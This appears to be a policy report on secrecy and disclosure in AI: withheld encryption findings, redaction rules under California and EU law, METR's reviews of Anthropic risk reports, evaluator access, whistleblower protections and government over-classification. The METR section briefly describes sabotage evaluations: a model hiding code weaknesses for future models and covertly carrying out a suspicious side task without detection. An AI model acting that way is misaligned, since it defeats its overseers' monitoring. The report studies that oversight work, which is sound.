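Her argument is harder to reconcile with the companies' new safeguards. A model that refuses to help develop attacks on widely used cryptography will also refuse an academic who wants to test that cryptography, unless the company makes an exception. The companies' statement does not mention one. The review group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Even a list of the systems that resisted could reveal information about the December findings, because readers would look for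 the systems missing from it.

The sharpest criticism of secrecy concerned the lattice papers. Anthropic had shared them privately with cryptographers in November, and rumours spread before publication. On 29 November a security engineer at Anthropic linked to the review group's new website without explaining its purpose, which led people to suspect a major breakthrough. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the delay "shameful" and thought the main paper had never needed such careful handling.

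An attempt to hint at the paper without revealing it also failed. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of its title, a fingerprint calculated from the text. Nobody can read the title from the hash, but anyone can guess a title, hash it and check whether the result matches. Hoskinson had not added random characters to make guessing impractical. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, according to thezvi.

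Glazer's criticism is persuasive for the lattice papers, because the attack was so impractical that publishing it a few weeks earlier would have done little harm. But Anthropic may have needed some of that time to have the work checked, and a mistaken claim to have weakened the new standards could also have caused a panic. Mallory Knodel defended the wait in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026), blaming the rumours on people who speculated instead of waiting for the disclosure. She also found it ironic that the review group, which cryptographers had formed to give calm advice, had added to the speculation.

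Secrecy about the separate findings caused a more serious problem. Until 5 December, the only recent discovery the public could examine was an attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Before the full papers came out, Carter had predicted that organisations would move away from lattice-based signatures. An organisation that decided to do so might have paused its upgrade and kept using the older systems, which had the undisclosed weaknesses. The review group had warned against such delay, but only because of quantum computers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had said on 30 November that they also had findings about older systems, they would have cleared up this confusion sooner, but attackers would also have had five more days to act on the hint.

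### Voluntary secrecy in 1981 and 2026

No source shows that the government classified the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic describe restrictions they imposed themselves, and a private discovery would not normally meet the conditions for classification. Officials may have classified their own analysis of the weaknesses, but they have not announced it.

In 1978 the US government tried to control private cryptography research with patent secrecy orders. It issued one to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and another to a group of inventors in Seattle who had built a voice scrambler. Both orders caused public protests, and the government lifted them within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, still believed that published research could help foreign governments protect their own messages or read American ones, so he sought an agreement with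 researchers instead.

In February 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of other researchers, not by restraining them.

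The 2026 arrangement is similar in that private researchers consulted the government before publishing, apparently without a legal order. But Davida and the Seattle inventors had designed ways to protect messages, so keeping their work secret deprived the public of that protection. Publishing the 2026 findings would mainly help attackers until users had replaced their systems.

Academic researchers in 1981 also depended on publishing for their careers, so they could be expected to resist an unreasonable request. OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to resist, because they compete with other AI developers and might want to keep their methods secret even if the government had no objection. Since the companies and the government both have reasons to prefer secrecy, nobody in the consultation clearly represents the researchers and users who would benefit from publication.

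It will also be hard to decide when to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems by mid-2027, but many other organisations will take longer. Even after everyone has finished, publishing the methods could help people read encrypted messages they had recorded earlier. To protect those messages, the methods would have to stay secret for as long as the contents are sensitive, and other researchers may well find the same weaknesses before then.

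## What outside reviewers, regulators and the public may see

OpenAI and Anthropic published only a short statement about the encryption weaknesses, and no law required them to explain what they left out. Companies have less freedom when they report on the risks of their own models. California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish some information about these risks, and both have rules on what a company may remove. Outside reviewers and employees can also dispute what a company removes, although contracts and secrecy laws limit what they may say in public.

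### Who reads a risk report

In its risk reports, Anthropic makes a case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. The people who write these reports can see the evidence behind them, but other readers normally see less of it.

| Reader | What they can normally see | Duty of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who work on the report | The full text and the evidence their work requires | Employment contract and company rules |
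| A contracted reviewer | The full text or one chapter, with answers to questions | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Another AI company | The public version, plus warnings about specific dangers | Agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | State law limits access to officials with a need to know |
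| The EU's AI Office | A full report on each covered model, if the company has signed the EU's code | Confidentiality rules in the EU's AI Act |
| The public | The redacted version | None |

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities specific to frontier models. A company that discovers a way around its safeguards can therefore warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness. The agreement covers specific dangers, and a company has little reason to give competitors the training details in a full risk report.

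Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors. According to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust may request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August 2026 report. Thezvi thought it should do so next time.

### Redaction rules in California and the European Union

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators.

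The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, whereas California requires companies to publish theirs.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
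|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Its framework, and summaries for each new frontier model | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Grounds for removing text | The developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with another law | Keeping safety and security measures effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information |
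| Duty to explain | The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows | None |
| Keeping the full information | Five years | At least 10 years for supporting documents |
| Regulator's access | No routine right to the unredacted text | Full framework and model reports, unless national security law requires a redaction |

Neither list includes embarrassment as a ground for redaction. California's list also omits promises to partners, and its trade secret ground covers only the developer's own secrets, so a partner's wish to stay anonymous would not justify a redaction unless another law required it. The European ground of sensitive commercial information is broader, and a company might argue that it covers an unflattering test result.

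In California, readers can see where a company has removed text and why, but no official routinely checks what was removed. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and would first need reason to suspect an improper redaction. In Europe, officials can compare the full report with the public summary, but the public may not know that anything is missing.

California also collects some information that it keeps from the public. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature,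 the governor or federal agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised, combined information about the incidents each year, so the public may learn how many occurred but not which companies were responsible.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

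Readers may learn little even from an unredacted framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, so outsiders could hardly tell whether they had kept their commitments. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

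### Five redactions in a report on sabotage

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how redaction works in practice. In an October 2025 pilot, METR (2025) read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full text of its next such report, the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It covers the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding weaknesses in code that a future model could exploit. The public version had five redactions, each explained in a footnote.

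METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied four tests to these redactions:

- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Did METR agree with the stated reasons?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Did any removed passage matter to METR's own disagreements with the report?

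Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four passages redacted for intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. It also thought Anthropic should have mentioned operational security as a reason for the public safety redaction. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm to itself.

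The label on the commercially sensitive passage could affect whether a company may remove it under the new rules. To remove such a passage from a document that SB 53 requires, the company would have to show that it was a trade secret or fell under another listed ground. Under the European code, commercial sensitivity would be enough to justify removing it.

Anthropic also told METR things that the report left out without marking the omission. For example, the report cited a test of how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also told METR that an automated scan,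 used to check whether training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human review suggested that these were no more worrying than the rest.

The public learned both facts because METR included them in its review. METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish the review, because their non-disclosure agreement let the company redact sensitive information and, during the pilot, veto the whole document. Anthropic did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model.

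Anthropic also revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions.

### Evidence left out without a redaction

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), its second review that spring, found no marked redactions in the section, which covers whether a model could automate research. (The five passages discussed above came from the sabotage report.) But the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. The review did not assess whether Anthropic should have published this evidence.

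The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that someone who chose it might have meant anything from almost no chance to nearly 50%. It also criticised the survey's framing, because the title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

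Anthropic's report claimed that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Another Anthropic document disclosed that five participants had first given more worrying answers and that the company had followed up with them. Only METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a "no". METR considered this a significant issue. With only 16 participants, one answer is 6% of the total.

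A redaction rule cannot expose this kind of error. SB 53 requires companies to explain what they redact from a document, but it requires only summaries of their risk assessments, so a company can leave evidence out without redacting anything. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might well cover an honest miscount.

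### A conclusion without its main evidence

In March, METR could tell readers that the redactions hardly affected its conclusions, but its November report about Anthropic had much more important gaps. The report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees and read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration in AI development. It also said that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely it could describe its estimates.

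Some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk are missing from the public text. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR published its conclusion that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but readers cannot check its reasoning on this question, which is one of the main ones in the report.

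Outsiders can still see some of the numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimated growth rate of 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of a public index of model abilities. METR also published results for several unreleased models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic had supplied for the purpose. METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally.

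Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

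His second reason is plausible, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's analysis without giving competitors the details.

### How much access a reviewer needs

Until January 2026, evaluators and companies had no common way to describe how much access an outside test involved. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels that account for access to the model, information about it and the time available for testing.

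| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | They also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They can examine all the model's internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the test |

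The information given to outside evaluators can include details of training data, safeguards and the company's own test results. An evaluator who knows how a safeguard works can look for its weak points, and one who has the company's results can look for dangers that its staff missed. The time allowed for testing also affects what evaluators can find. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

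Charnock and colleagues wanted to clarify the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. They match their access levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. The levels are descriptive, so a company that grants only AL1 access does not necessarily break the code.

More access also creates risks. Evaluators could work out a model's size from its probabilities, or unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another they review. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms.

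The levels do not cover an evaluator's right to publish, which was disputed that autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access*. On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement that gave METR more freedom. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

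Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing what they cover. METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers, but it still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio was in this tier when it began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

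Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that this kind of access lets the public judge the company without seeing material that might help attackers or competitors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside large banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chooses its evaluators, while a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. Experts told Reuters that Anthropic's role in choosing the evaluators raised doubts about their independence.

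### An employee who thinks a label hides a danger

According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. An employee at a company without such an arrangement may have to go to the authorities. A safety tester might be in this position if she finds that a safeguard often fails and her manager labels the result a trade secret, but she suspects that the real reason is embarrassment.

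In 2024 she might have been unsure whether she could speak at all. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to their shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the ban on criticism unless the ban also bound the company.

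In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and for the freedom to go public if other routes failed. The following month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

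SB 53 met some of these requests. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no breach of the law. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A safeguard failure that lets through expert help with a biological weapon might meet this definition, but one that sometimes lets through insults would not.

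The tester can also report a violation of SB 53 itself. For example, she could report the company for removing her result from a document the law requires and giving a false reason. Such reports partly make up for the lack of routine state checks, because employees may know what was removed. They don't help with a purely internal label, which the law does not regulate.

A covered employee may take her report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. A large developer must also let her report anonymously inside the company and give her monthly updates on its investigation. It must share the reports with its directors and officers at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. If the company dismisses her and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, it must prove by clear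 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the same result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. SB 53 does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist or posts the result online. It also does not generally forbid a company from asking departing staff not to criticise it, as long as the agreement leaves them free to make protected reports.

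The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act provides a separate defence against a lawsuit over the secret itself. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or include it in a court filing made under seal. A company must mention this immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement, or it loses the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from that employee.

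The federal immunity and SB 53 do not fully overlap. If the tester reported a serious danger that broke no law, SB 53 would protect her from retaliation, but the federal immunity might not cover her disclosure of the trade secret. A court might treat a lawsuit against her as retaliation, though SB 53 does not expressly say so. She would be safer if she could also identify a suspected violation, such as a misleading public statement about the risk.

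Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected European employees who report breaches of the AI Act. The protection extends to employees who go public after the authorities fail to act in time, or with reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

### When the information is classified

None of these laws lets the tester disclose government secrets freely. If she had found the same failure during a classified test for the Department of Defense, she could challenge the classification through the government's procedure. She could also report wrongdoing to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within an agency. In both cases she would have to use secure channels and speak only to people authorised to receive the information.

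Employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies can also report urgent concerns to Congress under a 1998 law. They first take the concern to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Journalists and reviewers such as METR have no role in this process.

Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not excuse an act that another law forbids, and the EU directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency or where federal law overrides it. A tester could therefore be legally protected when sending California's Attorney General an unclassified transcript of a dangerous failure, but sending a classified transcript of the same failure could be a crime.

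## How often governments classify too much

Criminal penalties for disclosing classified material are easier to justify if officials classify the right material. US auditors have checked several times and found mistakes in a large share of documents, but most of the mistakes they counted were paperwork errors.

A classified document can contain three kinds of error: the information may not need classifying, it may be classified at the wrong level, or it may be classified correctly but marked incorrectly, for example without the date when the classification ends. Marking errors can cause trouble, but they aren't over-classification, so a figure that combines all three kinds of error is a poor guide to how much the government keeps secret unnecessarily.

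### What the auditors found

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to review how their agencies classified information, first by September 2013 and again by September 2016. The table covers three of the 2013 reviews: those of the Department of Defense (DoD Inspector General, *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*, 2013), the Department of Justice (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *Audit of the Department of Justice’s Implementation*, 2013), and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS Office of Inspector General, *Reducing Over-classification of DHS’ National Security Information*, 2013). It also includes more recent inspections of five agencies, from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

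| Reviewer | Documents | How chosen | Errors of any kind | Over-classification | Commonest marking fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Inspector General | 220 | Described as a sample | 70% of documents | 23 documents (about 10%) "misclassified or over-classified" | Faults in the block that names the classifier |
| DOJ Office of the Inspector General | 141 | Picked by judgement to show a broad range of work in four parts of the department | 357 marking errors, often several in one document | "Several" documents, no rate | Missing or wrong source information |
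| DHS Office of Inspector General | 372 | Taken from headquarters and 13 components and offices | 16% of documents | No category for it | Wrong declassification date |
| Information Security Oversight Office | 161 | Taken during five inspections, with a target of about 1% of each agency's derivatively classified documents | 34% of documents | Checked, but no separate rate | Missing list of sources |

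The Defense Department's rate of over-classification was about 10%, not 70%. The 10% includes both information that needed no classification and information classified at the wrong level. One document in the sample was a template automatically marked Secret, although its whole content was that there was "nothing significant to report". Another contained analysis of a public report on corruption, and its author had cited no authority for classifying it. The inspector general did not believe that anyone had over-classified documents to hide wrongdoing or embarrassment.

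The true rate could be higher than 10%. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* called the review superficial because it dealt mainly with how staff classified information rather than whether they should have. For example, the inspector general checked 254 classification guides and found that they covered only subjects the executive order permits. But a fact about a weapons system can fall under a permitted subject and still be harmless. If a guide wrongly requires staff to classify such a fact, a document that follows the guide will probably pass an audit.

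The Justice Department's auditors found only isolated cases of over-classification. An FBI official had classified a terrorist watchlist nomination, although the FBI treats such nominations as unclassified, because he was following the habits of an agency where he used to work. In other cases, lawyers had classified passages that merely cited public laws. The auditors chose documents by judgement rather than at random, so their findings can't be used to estimate a rate of over-classification across the department's 8.4 million derivative decisions that year.

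An older audit came closer to measuring unnecessary secrecy because its auditors judged the records' contents as well as their markings. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office examined 1,353 of the more than 25,000 records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. It concluded that 24% clearly did not qualify for continued classification and another 12% were questionable. But agencies rarely try to make public records secret again, so the result may not apply to new documents.

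### What the government no longer counts

For many years agencies also reported how many classification decisions they made. In fiscal year 2004 they reported 351,150 original decisions and 15.3 million derivative ones (Information Security Oversight Office, *Report to the President 2004*). By 2014 original decisions had fallen to 46,800, but derivative decisions had risen to 77.5 million (Price, 2015, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*). The next year original decisions rose to 53,425 and derivative decisions fell by 32% (infoDOCKET, 2016, *Access to Information*).

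These swings may partly reflect changes in how agencies counted. Each component of Homeland Security compiled the figures in its own way, and two security chiefs there doubted that the estimates were accurate. Another agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but the 2024 inspections showed that most were replies to emails or forwarded copies. Even an exact count of classification decisions would not show how many were wrong.

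In its report for 2018, the Information Security Oversight Office announced that it was reforming its data collection over several years. It now gathers only data that it has to collect or that it considers useful for oversight or helpful to agencies. Its 2024 report doesn't give the number of classification decisions, but it does give the number of officials with original classification authority, which was 1,661, down from 4,007 in 2004.

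The cost figures are also unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting.

### Why restricting too much is the safer choice

*Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), a report by Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that officials overclassify because nearly all their incentives favour secrecy. They can lose a clearance or a job for failing to protect a real secret, but have little to fear from classifying a harmless memo, because supervisors rarely check such decisions and hardly ever punish them. Classifying a document also takes less effort than working out whether it needs to be classified.

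The Defense Department's review supports part of this argument. More than 60% of the derivative classifiers questioned had seen similar information classified at different levels, and most of those people used the higher level in their own documents. The inspector general called this a "better-safe-than-sorry" approach. The rules are partly responsible, because staff who reuse classified information must respect the original decision. If two sources are classified at different levels, choosing the higher one avoids giving either too little protection.

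Copying also spreads mistakes. A wrong label on an email can carry over to every reply, and some Defense Department email software supplied a default classification that users could accept without thinking. Every email sampled from that department contained a marking or classification error. Of 75 Homeland Security staff in components that had classification guides to prevent such mistakes, 15 had never seen them.

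Copying can lengthen secrecy too, because a document based on several sources takes the longest classification period among them. In 2011 agencies set a period of ten years or less in 70% of their original decisions, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). In the Homeland Security sample, mostly derivative documents, only 8% had a period of ten years or less. The figures cover different agencies, so copying may explain only part of the gap.

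Some officials restrict information because they want control over it. One official in the Justice Department's Criminal Division kept making new "original" classification decisions about information already covered by a guide he had written. He believed this gave him more control over who received the information and how they used it. A new decision can also extend the period of secrecy. If one official classified a fact for 25 years in 2002 and another did the same in 2012, the fact could stay secret until 2037 instead of 2027.

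Staff could correct such decisions by challenging them, but few appear to do so. Most of the Defense Department's respondents had received no training in how to do it. Homeland Security's staff had been trained, but some were still reluctant because they did not feel expert enough to disagree with the person who had classified the information, not because they feared retribution.

In 2024 the interagency appeals panel decided only one challenge from someone with authorised access. It upheld the National Security Agency's decision but required the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified. Agencies may have settled other challenges internally.

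### The case for caution

In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general also warned about under-classification, which can give adversaries information about important programmes, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022). The Drug Enforcement Administration told auditors in 2013 that other agencies had misused its information even when it carried an extra warning. In some cases the misuse had compromised an operation or damaged relations with a foreign country. Officials with that experience may reasonably think existing controls are too weak.

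Harmless facts can also become sensitive in combination. In an example from the FBI's classification guide, an agent may tell his supervisor that he is working on a "415J matter" without revealing a secret. But a document that links a case number to a particular country under investigation for national security reasons is Secret, because a reader who knew the link could learn about that investigation from later mentions of the number. An auditor who reads one document at a time may therefore judge a label unnecessary because he doesn't see that it protects such a link.

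Unclassified facts can be sensitive in combination, but officials can stretch this argument to cover almost anything. The Justice Department's general guide required staff to classify unclassified items if together they "would provide insight" into the department's functions, staffing or activities, among other things. The guide did not explain which combinations were dangerous, so the rule, taken literally, could apply to a staff directory. Officials in the National Security Division also cited the risk of combination when auditors questioned one of their reports, but accepted that the report lacked the details that would have justified classifying it. A reviewer can test a classifier's decision if the classifier names the facts and explains what they reveal together, which the FBI's guide shows is possible.

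### Estimates that are opinions

People debating secrecy often cite much higher figures. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, suggested to Congress that about half of classified information might be over-classified. Rodney McDaniel, an official on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council, thought that only about 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

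These people knew the system well, but they were giving their impressions, and none of them had applied a written test to a sample of documents. They also had different material in mind. Kean, for example, read much of his after the attacks his commission was investigating, when some of it was no longer sensitive. Their estimates are good evidence that experienced insiders considered over-classification common, but averaging them would not measure how common it was. The Washington Times (2013) still described the problem as "widely understood but unquantified" when it reported that congressional auditors planned to measure it.

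Successful appeals from the public cannot show how often governments classify too much. In 2024 the interagency panel ruled on 33 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It declassified 20 completely and six in part. But people chose which documents to appeal, so these may not be typical of classified documents. Some were also decades old, including papers on US involvement in Laos in 1961, and may have deserved protection when they were classified even if they no longer need it.

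### Remedies and their record

Goitein and Shapiro wanted agencies to test several reforms in pilot programmes. Officials would explain each classification decision on a short electronic form. Inspectors general would conduct spot checks, and people who repeatedly over-classified information would face consequences. Staff who left something unclassified in good faith would not be punished, and those who successfully challenged a classification could win a small cash prize. These measures directly address the imbalance in incentives, but the government did not test them together in its later reviews.

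Agencies concentrated on procedure. Homeland Security cut its classification guides from 74 to 45 and planned to replace its outdated marking software. The Defense Department's inspector general made 13 recommendations in 2013. Three years later the department had fully carried out two and partly carried out the other 11, according to The Black Vault's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information*. These counts measure compliance with the recommendations and don't show whether staff over-classified less.

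The large fall in the number of officials with original classification authority probably had little effect, because nearly all classification decisions are derivative. Some of the remaining officials hardly use their authority. At one agency inspected in 2024, four officials had this authority but had made no classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

Marking software that makes an author choose a level and cite a source could prevent some copied mistakes, but software that fills in Secret by default will produce more of them. By 2013 the Defense Department was preparing instructions to remove such defaults. In 2024 inspectors were still recommending marking software to agencies that lacked it. Eight of the nine classification guides they examined were deficient in some way.

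### Which incentives exist in an AI company

AI companies have not published comparable audits of their labels, so any comparison must rely on their rules and on evidence from government. In both settings, people are probably blamed more for leaks than for excessive restrictions. An employee who reveals a training method may lose her job, while one who labels a harmless note "highly restricted" may only annoy colleagues. Conjecture's published policy, for example, provides for dismissing people who leak on purpose but sets no penalty for restricting too much.

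Labels can spread by copying in companies too. When Slack channel names include a sensitivity level, as METR's do, staff may treat every message in a channel as equally sensitive. Employees may challenge labels even less often than government staff do, because they may have no formal right to do so. Companies also differ from US agencies in that trade secret law rewards them for caution and their managers can usually restrict an internal document just because it is embarrassing.

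Other pressures discourage over-classification at AI companies. Employees there face a weaker threat of prison than people who handle government secrets. Excessive secrecy also hurts a company when its engineers repeat each other's work and fall behind a competitor. That gives executives a reason to loosen the rules, although the employee who chooses a label may never notice the harm. Researchers who want to publish also have a personal reason to object, which intelligence analysts seldom have. But they can object only to restrictions they know about, and they have less reason to do so if the document isn't their own.

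## What over-classification does to staff compliance

Staff who think a label is unnecessary may stop taking labels seriously instead of challenging them. Justice Potter Stewart warned of this in 1971 in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court case in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. He wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", and he expected cynical and careless people to disregard such a system and self-interested people to manipulate it.

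Stewart offered no evidence for this and introduced the point with "I should suppose". The outcome didn't depend on it, because the judges had to decide whether a court could block publication, not how officials treat their files.

Stewart might be right for three reasons. People have limited attention, so each extra label leaves less for the others. Restrictions also slow down work, which gives people a reason to get around them. And someone who keeps finding harmless material behind a label may conclude that the label means little. Stewart seems to have been thinking mainly of this loss of credibility, but most research on workplaces is about rules that slow people down.

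### Rules that get in the way of the job

The research closest to an AI company's situation concerns confidential business information. Hannah and Robertson (2015), in *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?*, studied employees of two high-tech organisations. Some confidentiality rules disrupted the employees' work, so they had to choose between obeying and doing their jobs well. They often broke these rules, or bent them to meet some requirements while still getting the work done.

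*The hazards of Confidential Information rules in the workplace* (2015), a summary from the Beedie School of Business at Hannah's university, describes three kinds of tension behind this behaviour. Some rules obstructed the work itself, some interrupted the flow of information between employees and their professional contacts, and others prevented people from fulfilling the role they identified with. Hannah gave the example of engineers at Apple, who had reportedly lost permission to take prototypes off campus and felt they couldn't do their jobs properly without field testing.

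The researchers also identified three ways employees got round the rules. Some took shortcuts past rules that slowed them down. Some conspired with one another to avoid a rule. Others disclosed selectively, telling outside contacts only part of a secret.

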